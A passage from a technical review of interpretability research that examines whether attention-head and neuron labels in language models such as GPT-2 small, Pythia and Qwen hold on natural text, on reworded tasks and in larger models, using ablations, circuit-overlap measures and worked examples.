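To cover all positions, McDougall and colleagues used an ablation that removes everything the head does except copy suppression. The ablation keeps information from only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicts will come next, and replaces what the head would take from other tokens with an average. It lets the head use each remaining token only to lower that token's own score. In "All's fair in love and", the head can still lower the score of "love" but can do almost nothing else.

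The researchers then measured how far the restricted head moved the model's predictions from those of the intact model. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. If the intact model gives token i the probability pᵢ and the altered model gives it qᵢ, then

D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The result is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they diverge. For comparison, the researchers also replaced the head's whole direct contribution to the output with its average. They averaged both divergences over OpenWebText and calculated:

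effect explained = 1 − (D with only copy suppression left ÷ D with the head's contribution averaged out)

McDougall and colleagues found that copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect overall, and 88.1% at the 1% of positions where removing the head mattered most. To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose averaging out the head gives a divergence of 0.100 and leaving only copy suppression gives 0.0231. The effect explained is then 1 − 0.0231/0.100 = 0.769, or 76.9%.

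Part of the other 23.1% of the head's effect is probably copy suppression that the ablation fails to preserve, so other functions probably account for less than 23.1%. The head often suppresses words related to an earlier word along with the word itself. After "prisons", for example, it may suppress "prison" more than "prisons", and the ablation discards that effect.

McDougall and colleagues also tried a stricter ablation, which recalculated the head's attention using only what the model was predicting and which exact tokens were present. This explained 25% of the effect. Adding related words and a fitted adjustment for each token raised the figure to 61%. In most of the worst remaining failures, the head was attending to a capitalized word, and they suspect that their method missed further copy suppression. They also accept that the head has other important functions.

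The percentage depends on the measure as well. Copy suppression accounts for 82% of the head's net effect on prediction loss, but only 45% when increases and decreases in loss can't cancel out. Much of the effect cancels because the head worsens predictions at almost as many positions as it improves them. Similar ablations also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, so although the 76.9% for head 10.7 was the highest, the relevant baseline is well above zero.

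Despite these reservations, there is good evidence that head 10.7's main role on natural data is copy suppression. "Copy suppression" is a better label than "negative name mover", which describes the same behavior on sentences where copying is always right. The evidence does not support using the head's activity as a precise signal, because McDougall and colleagues could not predict exactly when or how strongly the head would suppress a token.

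### When other heads make up for a missing one

The backup name movers are an example of self-repair, in which later components compensate for the removal of an earlier one. Self-repair complicates any test of necessity. Removing the name movers does little harm on the template task even though they normally supply the answer, so someone who saw only that ablation might conclude they were unimportant.

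Copy suppression produces some of this repair without any head taking over the name movers' function. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the logit difference, a negative head subtracts 1, and a backup head contributes nothing, for a total of 2. When the name movers are removed, the negative head has no prediction to suppress, so its contribution rises from −1 to 0. The backup head's contribution rises from 0 to 1.5, which makes the new total 1.5. Removing heads that contributed 3 has lowered the total by only 0.5, so the repair is 2.5. The negative head supplied 1 of that, or 40%.

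McDougall and colleagues made this calculation for every head that could respond to the removal of the name movers. The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, supplied 39% of the repair. The backup heads work differently. They normally attend less to a name that the name movers are already copying. Once the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend to that name more and copy it themselves. The researchers could not fully identify the signal that triggers this change.

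Ordinary ablation is a poor way to find backup heads because they do so little in the intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of removing each one from the intact model, and a backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head only 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. That rose to 94% when the researchers instead ranked heads by how much each one's effect grew once the name movers had been removed.

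Self-repair also occurs outside templates. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads from models of several families and sizes running on text from their full training distribution. Later components partly compensated for the removal. The amount of compensation varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes the model overcorrected. Some of the repair came from a few neurons and from the step that rescales the residual stream before the final prediction, rather than from attention heads. A small ablation effect on web text is therefore weak evidence that a head doesn't perform its labeled function.

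### Successor heads

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". The researchers labeled these heads using word lists instead of sentence templates. They took tokens from eight kinds of ordered sequence, such as numbers, days, months and letters, and passed each one through a head's copying parameters. A head counted as a successor head if, for more than half of the tokens, it favored the next item over every other item in the sequence. They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

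Gould and colleagues then examined the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B on 128 random passages from the Pile. At each position, they replaced the head's direct contribution with its average and recorded whether the model predicted the next token less well. Where the head helped, they sorted the cases by what it had attended to and what came next:

- **Succession** covered cases where the next token followed on from an item the head had attended to, as when "15" came after "14".
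- **Acronyms** included "MR" as the start of an abbreviation for "Medical Research Council Technology".
- **Copying** meant that the next token had already appeared and the head had attended to it.
- **Greater-than** cases had a next token from later in the sequence than an item the head had attended to, such as "third" when the head had attended to "first".

Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's benefit, the largest share of any category, and 28.7% of the benefit fit none of the four categories. When the researchers replaced the head's output with its output on another passage, rather than with an average, succession accounted for 33% and each of the other three categories accounted for 10% or 11%.

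The label therefore names a real function, but the successor head is often active when the model isn't counting. The evidence is much stronger that the head matters when the model is counting. Gould and colleagues collected 64 passages from the Pile in which the next token was the next number or letter in a list. In all 64, removing the successor head lowered the correct token's logit more than removing any other head did. They describe this as evidence that the head is necessary for numbered lists, but it shows only that the head contributed more than any other, not that the model would have got the lists wrong without it.

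### All 144 heads of GPT-2 small

Researchers studied these heads in detail because they were interesting, so they may not be typical. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* gives a rougher account of every head in GPT-2 small. The researchers extracted learned features from the output of each attention layer and estimated how much each head contributed to each feature. For every head, they took the ten features it contributed to most and looked at the text that activated them.

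Only 14 of the 144 heads had ten closely related features. The researchers concluded that about 90% of the heads perform at least two different tasks. They checked one case, head 10.2, without using features. It appeared both to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and to complete the random-looking ends of web links. Removing it did more damage to each task than removing any other head in its layer. (The researchers built artificial examples of both tasks for this check.)

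The 90% estimate is rough. Unrelated features are fairly good evidence that a head has several functions, though a person might overlook what connects them. Ten related features are only weak evidence that a head has a single function, because its other functions may be further down the list. The method also misses functions that several heads perform together.

Comparing the inventory and the studies of individual heads with the original labels gives three kinds of outcome:

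| Head | Original label | Behavior on ordinary text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | Previous-token head | All ten features fit the label | Label held |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token head | Eight of ten features fit the label | Label held |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | Suppresses copied words of many kinds | Too narrow |
| 9.9 | Name mover | Copies words, usually names, and does some induction | Slightly too narrow |
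| 7.9 | S-inhibition head | Features for phrases that give reasons, such as "just because" | Probably one function of several |
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | Copies digits and completes web links | One function of several |
| 10.6 | Backup name mover | Features for official titles | Probably one function of several |
| Pythia-1.4B's top successor head | Successor head | Also completes acronyms, copies and chooses larger numbers | One function of several |

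The labels that held describe where a head attends, such as "the previous token" or "an earlier copy of this token", and these descriptions apply to almost any text. The labels that did worst describe a head's part in solving one task. Backup name movers are an extreme case, since their name describes what they do after an experimenter has damaged the model. The inventory shows that these heads do other things in the intact model. This does not contradict the label, because features from an intact model would rarely show the backup function.

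A label that describes attention can still be hard to match to a head's features. Head 0.1 scored as a duplicate-token head both on the templates and on random tokens, but its top six features in the inventory all concern the word "of". Perhaps the head was attending to earlier copies of "of", which would fit both descriptions, but the inventory isn't enough to tell.

### Newer and larger models

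These results date from 2022 to 2024, and GPT-2 small has only about 124 million parameters. No one appears to have studied a single head on natural text in a much larger model as closely as McDougall and colleagues did. They found signs of copy suppression in GPT-2 Medium and weaker ones in Pythia models. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found a version of copy suppression in toy models that sort lists, but there the suppressing head ran in parallel with the copying head and could not receive its output, so it couldn't have been correcting that head's prediction.

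Several more recent studies use newer models but keep the constructed tasks. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026), for example, applies the indirect-object task to Pythia and Qwen2.5 models of up to about 7 billion parameters. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied three Pythia models, the largest with 1 billion parameters, and identified one head in each that lowers the score of the repeated name. In the sentence about the store, that name is "John", so these heads help the model answer correctly, whereas 10.7 lowers the correct answer, "Mary". Both kinds of head suppress a name that has already appeared. Without tests on ordinary text, it is hard to say whether they do the same job there.

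Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for heads with the name movers' attention pattern in three models that each use about 1 billion parameters at a time. He removed the top five in each model, and compared the effect on accuracy with the average over ten random sets of heads from the same layers:

| Model | Accuracy when intact | Change without the five heads | Average change without random heads |
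|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 58.6% | −18 points | −0.5 points |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | −17 points | −9.6 points |
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | +7 points | +2.7 points |

Attending to the right name therefore doesn't show that a head supplies the answer. Xu classifies the heads in Pythia 1B as correlates of the task instead of causes, but another of his results suggests that they do contribute. Removing the top S-inhibition heads from that model cost 33 points, while removing them together with the name-mover heads cost 53 and made the model prefer the wrong name. The name-mover heads may matter mainly when other heads are missing, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. (Xu also reports that GPT-2 small picks the correct name over the repeated one only 57% of the time, far below Wang and colleagues' 99.3%. The sentences are very similar, so the gap probably reflects some difference in set-up.)

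*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studied questions with several correct answers, where the model must avoid repeating itself. Attention to the answers already given lowered their scores, much as copy suppression would. Most heads did some promoting and some suppressing of answers, which makes a label like "suppression head" harder to apply.

*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) comes closest to an inventory of heads in a large model. It examined six layers of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, and scored 192 heads on 95 English sentences for eight functions chosen in advance. It classified 38 heads (20%) as having a single function. That figure isn't comparable to the 14 of 144 (about 10%) in GPT-2 small, because a Gemma head qualified by scoring at least 1.5 times the average on one function and could also have had functions that weren't among the eight.

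*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) tested its descriptions more directly. Each description is a short program that predicts where a head attends, and the test replaced heads' real attention patterns with the programs' predictions. Replacing up to 30–40% of the heads did not significantly reduce performance on multiple-choice reasoning questions. This figure overstates how useful the programs are, because the heads replaced first were the easiest to describe, and these were largely heads that send their attention to an uninformative token and contribute almost nothing. For the heads replaced after those, the programs preserved the model's predictions better than simple ablations did.

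## Do the same components do the work when the task is reworded or made realistic?

Moving from one sentence template straight to web pages changes many things at once, so we can't tell which change made a label fail. In several studies from 2026, researchers made smaller changes. They kept the task but varied how common the words were, how the sentence was built, where it came from or what the answers meant, then checked whether the same components still performed it.

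Most of these studies describe a circuit by its edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component. Researchers measure the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of shared edges by the number that appear in either circuit. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 54 have an overlap of 54/146, or 0.37.

Edge overlap is stricter than component overlap. Suppose one circuit connects head A to head C and head B to head D, while another connects A to D and B to C. The two circuits contain the same four heads but share no edges. Labels apply to components, so low edge overlap between two circuits does not necessarily cast doubt on the labels.

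### Rarer words

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) made the smallest change in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, varying only how common the words were. Their task was pure copying. Each input had five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again, and the model should then produce the sixth. They drew the words from four frequency bands in the training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They extracted three circuits for each condition in each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75. Their algorithm removes an edge whenever the model's output barely changes without it.

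In the largest model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, circuits from different bands overlapped by only 0.37 on average, but two circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.39. The low overlap between bands therefore doesn't show that the model handles rare and common words differently. Many edges can evidently substitute for one another, and small differences in the inputs determine which ones the algorithm keeps. The band had a statistically reliable but tiny effect on which edges it kept.

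To find out whether the edges peculiar to one band did anything special for that band, the researchers began with a core of edges that appeared in all five conditions. They added the edges found in only one condition and measured how much accuracy rose, both on that condition and on the others:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions ÷ gain on the edges' own condition

A value of 1 means the edges help equally in every condition, and 0 means they help only in the condition where the algorithm found them. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points in the condition where they were found and by 73.3 in the others, an efficiency of 97%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by 1 point. The smallest of the five models had the lowest efficiency, 81%, and copied the right word only 30% to 67% of the time, depending on the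 band.

In another test, the researchers took the residual stream at the final position while the model read words from one band, and inserted it into a run on words from another. The four larger models then gave the first run's answer at least 94% of the time. The later layers could use the state regardless of which band it came from.

To check that these tests can tell different mechanisms apart, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorized table. Ablation confirmed that six of the trained models relied on attention heads for copying and MLPs for recall. In those six models, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with a transfer efficiency of −0.06. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated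 extractions under one rule. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

The familiar labels were largely reliable. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, all 25 heads that showed the induction attention pattern belonged to the shared core. The edges that varied came disproportionately from heads that attend to the first token or spread their attention across many tokens.

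Whole circuits, however, transferred imperfectly. In the same model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits found with common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words kept more edges. Even so, the common-word circuit omits connections that the model uses for rarer words.

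The researchers also repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, where a model must choose between "is" and "are". Transfer efficiency was between 94% and 99% across three bands of word frequency. But each task used a fixed sentence form, so these tests did not measure the effect of rewording. The algorithm kept or removed each edge at every position in the text at once, which could hide differences in where the model used that edge.

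### Reworded sentences

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) also used subject-verb agreement in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, but they changed the sentences themselves. They used 15 sentence patterns, each with a singular and a plural version. They extracted a separate circuit from GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 sentences and compared the circuits.

The patterns fell into two groups. Circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. Extraction noise can't explain this, because it would have lowered the overlap within groups too. Wu and colleagues also found template-dependent circuits in Pythia-160M and on the indirect-object task. They conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase a task in countless ways.

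Most of this evidence concerns which edges the circuits contain, and not whether a circuit from one pattern would work on another. Wu and colleagues do give one worked example of transfer. It involves the sentence openings "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent". Their circuits shared 164 of 1,302 edges, an overlap of 0.13. The researchers ran each sentence with each circuit and subtracted the probability of the wrong verb forms from that of the right ones:

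| Sentence | Whole model | Its own circuit | The other sentence's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

Transfer worked fairly well in one direction and failed in the other. The negative score shows that the circuit did not carry over. Wu and colleagues go further and interpret it as the circuit pushing the model the wrong way, which is doubtful because of how their test works. It freezes everything outside the circuit at its values for a sentence of the opposite number, here "The teachers the parents". That sentence takes a plural verb, so a circuit that contributed nothing would probably also have scored below zero.

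The two sentences also differ in how far the verb is from its subject. In the first, the next verb agrees with "senators", several words back, so some component has to carry the noun's number forward. In the second, the next verb agrees with "parent", the word just before it, as in "The teachers the parent likes", so the number doesn't need to be carried forward. Both cases are subject-verb agreement, but the model could reasonably need different components for them. It is unclear whether this difference is what separates the two groups of patterns.

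Wu and colleagues argue that if a person can do a task with one procedure, a model that uses several is wasting capacity, and that better training might merge them. They looked for merging in models trained with most of their parameters forced to zero, a method that earlier work had found to shrink circuits. On a task of closing quotation marks in computer code, the circuits for different templates were smaller in one such model, but they overlapped no more (0.31) than in an ordinary model with similar performance (0.37).

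### The same head with different inputs

Even when two prompts use the same components, the mechanism can differ. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for every prompt in the indirect-object task. For each important attention head, the method identifies the directions in the residual stream that make the head attend where it does, and the earlier components that wrote them. Two circuits can therefore contain the same head but differ in what it responds to.

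The prompts combined two name orders with 15 wordings. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by whether the correct name came first or second, and wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed smaller clusters that followed the wording. The kind of rewording that matters depends on the model, so a robustness check on one model is weak evidence about another.

Head 9.9, one of the original name movers in GPT-2 small, appeared in the circuits for both name orders but received very different signals in each. In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct name comes second. Four earlier heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 attended to the marked name and copied it. When the correct name comes first, that mark would point to the wrong person, and the head instead relied on more general cues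 about parallel structure.

These descriptions are tentative because a language model wrote them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a statistical test of whether their descriptions were meaningful. But the difference between the signals does not depend on the descriptions.

The label "name mover" still applies after this change because it describes what the head outputs. A more detailed label, such as "copies the second name in a pair", would have been right for half of the prompts. Franco and colleagues saw a similar pattern in mGPT, a multilingual model, when they translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese. The model reused components across languages, but some of the signals between them were specific to one language.

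### New structures and real sentences

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tested whether one fixed circuit kept working on new sentences, whereas the studies so far mostly ask which edges or signals make up a circuit. They built the circuit from sentence openings such as "The guard near the doctors" in the 1-billion-parameter model pythia-1b. It has 18 neurons and one attention head, 13.7. Ten of the neurons process the subject's number, the head carries it to the position where the model predicts the verb, and the other eight neurons adjust the scores of the verb forms.

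To test the circuit, the researchers ran a singular sentence but gave the circuit the activations it had on the plural version. They measured the model's preference for the singular verb as a difference in log-probability, and calculated:

sufficiency = (preference before the swap − preference after it) ÷ (preference on the singular sentence − preference on the plural one)

This measure of sufficiency differs from that of Barez and colleagues, which measures how well a model performs when only the labeled components are left. Here, a score of 100% would mean changing the circuit has the same effect as changing the noun. On the original sentences, the preference was 3.48 before the swap and −2.29 after it. On the plural version, it was −3.48. Sufficiency was therefore (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48), or 83%. The researchers also measured necessity, the share of the preference lost under mean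 ablation.

| Type of sentence | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (used to find the circuit) | "The guard near the doctors" | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | "The guard that liked the doctor" | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | "The guard that the doctor liked" | 76% | 80% |
| Subject alone | "The guard" | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | "The origins of Imagism" | 73% | 82% |

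The circuit also worked under most of the smaller changes Yao and colleagues tried, including new nouns and verbs, extra adjectives, and opening phrases such as "At the office". But it failed when they added an adverb after the prepositional phrase, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The distance between subject and verb can't be the reason, because the relative clauses put just as many words between them. Evidently, how large a change looks to a person is a poor predictor of whether a circuit will still work.

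The result on Wikipedia is encouraging, but the test covered a narrow range of sentences. The researchers selected 80 examples, wrote a version of each with the opposite grammatical number, and changed past-tense verbs to the present. Nearly all the examples consist of "The", a noun, and a phrase attached to the noun, which is close to the original template. The test shows that the circuit can work on real vocabulary and subject matter, but not how well it works on questions, pronouns or the many other forms that subjects take in ordinary text.

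This circuit worked across several structures, whereas Wu and colleagues found groups of agreement circuits with almost no common edges. These results may not conflict, because the studies differed in more than the models they used. In all of Yao and colleagues' templates, the verb agrees with the first noun, and in all but the shortest one ("The guard"), the model has to carry that noun's number past other words. Wu and colleagues also included sentences in which the verb agrees with the second noun, which comes right before it. In addition, Yao and colleagues measured whether a circuit worked, while Wu and colleagues mostly measured which edges belonged to it.

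Yao and colleagues do not consider their circuit complete, because another head, 15.2, also carries some information about number. They also found that the main head changed during training. The model had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, when heads 15.7 and 15.2 carried almost all the information. By step 18,000, head 13.7 had become the most important. Here too, a label assigned early in training would have become outdated, although accuracy had hardly changed.

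### Invented and meaningful answers

A task can also be made more realistic by changing its answers. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied prompts in which each example sentence is followed by an invented category name. "The soup was cold and the waiter rude" might be labeled "bar", and "A gorgeous evening with old friends" might be labeled "foo". The prompt ends with a new sentence, and the model has to choose its category. The names are arbitrary, so the model can learn what they mean only from the prompt.

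In three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, the researchers found a circuit that works like a lookup table:

1. In the middle layers, about 20 "writer" heads record each example sentence's class at the position of its category name.
2. At the end of the prompt, about 90 "reader" heads attend to the names whose recorded class matches the new sentence, and copy those names.
3. About two dozen "brake" heads lower the score of the most recent name, which the model would otherwise favor.

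The head counts are for Qwen3-4B, one of the three models. The readers resemble induction heads, except that they match the class of a sentence instead of a repeated token.

Gao and Gao then tested the circuit on four more natural distinctions: animals or food, English or Spanish, questions or statements, and good or bad experiences. They kept only the circuit's heads active at the end of the prompt and replaced every other head's output with that head's output on a similar prompt. They scored the model by its margin, the log-probability of the right category name minus that of the wrong one. A margin of 1 means that the model assigns the right name about 2.7 times the probability of the wrong one.

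The circuit still worked with invented names. In Qwen3-4B, the margin barely changed with one set of names and rose by 0.96 with another, probably because some of the disabled heads had been lowering it. In Llama-3.2-3B, the margin fell by 0.58 and 0.11, compared with 1.5 and 1.3 when the researchers kept a random set of heads instead. In SmolLM3-3B, it fell by 0.82 and 0.47, again much less than with random heads.

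The result was different when the category names were ordinary words, such as "animal" and "food". The model could now use the meanings of the words as well as the examples. To separate the two influences, Gao and Gao ran each prompt again with the names exchanged, so that sentences about animals were labeled "food". Meaning and examples agree in the first version and conflict in the second. It follows that:

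part that follows the examples = (normal margin + exchanged margin) ÷ 2

part that follows word meaning = (normal margin − exchanged margin) ÷ 2

For Qwen3-4B, the margins were 5.40 and 0.35, so the two parts were about 2.9 and 2.5. Almost half of the model's preference came from the meaning of the words. That part did not run through the circuit and depended much more on MLPs outside it.

The circuit also did worse at the job the researchers had named it for. The original heads preserved only a quarter to a half of the part that follows the examples. Gao and Gao searched for the missing components in Qwen3-4B and found another 110 heads, bringing the circuit to 189 of the model's 1,152. With invented names, the new heads had attended in the same way but had hardly affected the answer. With the larger set, Qwen3-4B lost only 0.16 of 2.87, which could have been due to chance. Enlarged sets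 in the other two models preserved 81% and 86%, though under a gentler form of ablation.

The heads originally labeled as readers still did that job on prompts with meaningful names, so their labels were correct. But the list of readers was far from complete, and the tests with invented names could not have revealed this. Someone who monitored only the original heads on these prompts would have missed much of how the model used the examples, as well as everything that came from word meaning.

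Natural data can itself spoil a test of this kind. In an earlier attempt, Gao and Gao replaced the output of the heads outside the circuit with averages over natural text. The margin with one set of invented names fell from 1.13 to −0.79, but it was about as low when they kept a random set of heads (−0.83) or no heads at all (−0.82). Averages from such different text had pushed the model so far from its usual state that no set of heads could have worked, so the drop wasn't evidence against the circuit. They had to take the replacements from prompts that matched the task.

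These prompts are still artificial, even with realistic category names. They contain short sentences, two categories and at most 12 examples, and Gao and Gao make no claims about longer or more open-ended tasks. They also tested the 189 heads from the base version of Qwen3-4B in the version trained to follow instructions. There, the heads preserved 79% of the part that follows the examples, while a random set of the same size preserved none of it.

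### Retrieval heads

Retrieval heads are attention heads that find information in a long document. Researchers usually identify them with the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which they insert a sentence, the needle, into a long unrelated text and ask the model a question that the sentence answers.

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) introduced the label "retrieval head" and a retrieval score. When the model writes a token from the needle, a head gets credit if its strongest attention is on that token in the needle. The score is the share of the needle's tokens for which the head gets credit, averaged over many documents. If the needle has ten tokens and the head gets credit for six, it scores 0.6 on that document.

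Fewer than 5% of heads in the studied models qualified. Removing them made the models fail to find the needle and invent answers, while removing random other heads did not. This is good evidence that the qualifying heads are necessary for the test. But even on this test, not all of them were active every time. In Llama-2-7B, 12 of these heads attended to the needle whatever the surrounding text, and the rest did so only in some contexts.

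*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) found that the heads doing the retrieval change even from one generated token to the next. A score averaged over whole answers hides this. A head with a moderate average could be weakly involved throughout or essential for a few tokens, and a monitor would need to treat the two cases differently.

The score also counts only exact copying. Real questions often require paraphrasing the document or combining several passages, and a head could find the relevant passage without attending to the next word to be written. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) therefore scored heads by how much attention goes from the words of a question to the passage that contains the answer, using a small number of examples from realistic tasks.

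This criterion picks out a different set of heads. The researchers used these heads' attention to select the most relevant parts of a long text, and gave the model only those parts. On two tests that require reasoning over several passages, performance improved by more than 10% compared with giving the model the full text. This shows that the heads' attention is a good guide to relevance. It is weaker evidence about what the heads contribute when the model reads the full text, because the improvement came from shortening the input.

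Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, fine-tuned models for three long-document tasks on data ranging from real examples to purely symbolic ones, then identified the retrieval heads in each model. The heads from synthetic data overlapped heavily with those from real data, but the models trained on synthetic data performed worse. These models did better on the real task when they had more of the retrieval heads found with real data.

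In this case, overlap did track performance. This may be partly because the study compared whole heads, selected by what they do, rather than individual edges, which an algorithm can choose almost arbitrarily. But interventions showed that the retrieval heads were necessary but not fully sufficient to explain the models' performance, so the training data must also have affected other components.

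### How far the labels carry

Labels for a general operation, such as "induction head" or "name mover", still held when word frequency, name order or language changed. The agreement circuit still held with new sentence structures and real vocabulary, but not with an added adverb. When the answers had meanings of their own, the labeled heads kept their roles but accounted for much less of the result. Of the four claims, presence generally held most often and completeness least often. None of these circuit studies tested exclusivity, because they examined the components only on versions of the task.

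Low overlap between two circuits is poor evidence on its own that a model has switched mechanisms. Two circuits for the same inputs may share few edges because many edges are interchangeable, and circuits with different edges may still contain the same heads. It is better evidence if a circuit found on one set of inputs fails on the other, provided that the circuit works on its own inputs and the test can detect a successful transfer. By that standard, the evidence for separate mechanisms is strong in the small models that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained on two rules. It is suggestive for the agreement sentences in GPT-2 small, where a systematic transfer test between the two groups of patterns would help settle the question.

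## Why can a label be right on the test and wrong elsewhere?

A label that is right on a probe task can be wrong elsewhere for several reasons, and each needs a different check. The component may have a second function that the test doesn't trigger, or it may be inactive in some kinds of text. A direction in activation space may track a concept in only one dataset. A component may also get its label by chance, or because the test inputs differed in a way the researchers overlooked. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same component.

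### Several functions in one component

In the simplest case, a component has several functions but the probe task tests only one. For example, some successor heads also copy words and complete acronyms. The test result is correct, and the component may well perform the labeled function on natural data, but it performs other functions there too.

Work from 2026 challenges the standard view that most neurons are like this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model's computation as learned features are. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October) counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", so a neuron with one function when positive and another when negative counts as two single-function poles. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, it estimated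 that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (November 2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. Neurons often fire on unrelated inputs, but they contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (November 2026) found a similar pattern when they grouped the uses of each neuron in another Qwen model into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some had several unrelated functions.

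These results make it less likely that a randomly chosen neuron combines unrelated functions, but the 90% figure is rough. Cammarata notes that it depends on how weak an activation one considers and on what counts as one thing. But an earlier paper, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, found that in AlexNet, an old image model, explanations based on single neurons were less complete and harder to understand than explanations based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

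inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, plans a labeling study to test the 90% figure directly. The objection published so far concerns how many neurons a model needs at once. When only the most active neurons could stay on and the loss could rise by at most 2.9%, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. This bears on completeness. Even if every one of those neurons has a single job, a label on one of them describes very little of what the model is doing.

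The neuron results are also compatible with the finding that about 90% of heads in GPT-2 small have at least two functions. A head has more room for several functions because the vector it adds to the residual stream depends on which tokens it attends to, whereas a neuron can change only the size and sign of its vector. Most of the disputed labels are for heads.

Even a neuron with a single function can have the wrong label. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes "John" more likely as the next token, both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. A researcher who probed the model with questions about hacking tools might wrongly call it a password-cracking neuron, and one who used Bible questions might wrongly call it a Gospel neuron. An automated description of the neuron, written from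 the text that activates it, doesn't mention John.

Cammarata similarly describes a neuron that at first responded to the letters "iy". During training it came to respond to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Cammarata regards this as one function that has grown offshoots. But a probe made of letter strings would yield the label "detects iy", and nobody could predict the response to "do it yourself" from that label.

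A probe can also pick up activity that has little effect on the model. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence at extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If a probe task raises a neuron only to its 80th percentile, the researcher might name the neuron for behavior that the rest of the model barely uses.

To check whether a component has other functions, a researcher can collect natural examples in which it has a large effect, whatever the topic, and count how many fit the label. If many don't, the researcher can then look at what the component contributes in those cases. The John neuron contributes the same thing each time, so it has one function and needs a better label. A head that copies digits in one passage and completes a web link in another has two functions.

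A random sample can still miss a rare function. Tigges and colleagues describe a Colorado neuron that also has a rare "Tornado" mode. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) responded to the neuron studies by noting that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems in unexpected situations. An ordinary sample of text contains few such situations.

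### Heads that switch off in some contexts

A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when nothing earlier in the text is useful. Many heads then put most of their attention on the first token and copy almost nothing from it. Researchers call the first token an attention sink and call a head in this state dormant.

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, first studied this in a transformer with one head and one MLP, trained on sequences of characters. After most characters, the next one depended only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. Three characters, "t", "e" and the space, were triggers, and the character after a trigger was a copy of the one before the trigger. In the trained model, the head attended to the preceding character at triggers and to the start of the sequence everywhere else. Zeroing the head made the copying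 worse than random guessing and left the other predictions unaffected. Zeroing the MLP reduced the other predictions to near chance, while the copying stayed clearly better than chance.

Guo and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in Llama 2-7B. Head 25 in layer 16 was active on code from GitHub, but on Wikipedia it attended mostly to the first token. Zeroing its output raised the model's loss significantly on code but only minimally on Wikipedia. They report that many other heads also depend on context and that they chose this one because its condition was easy to state.

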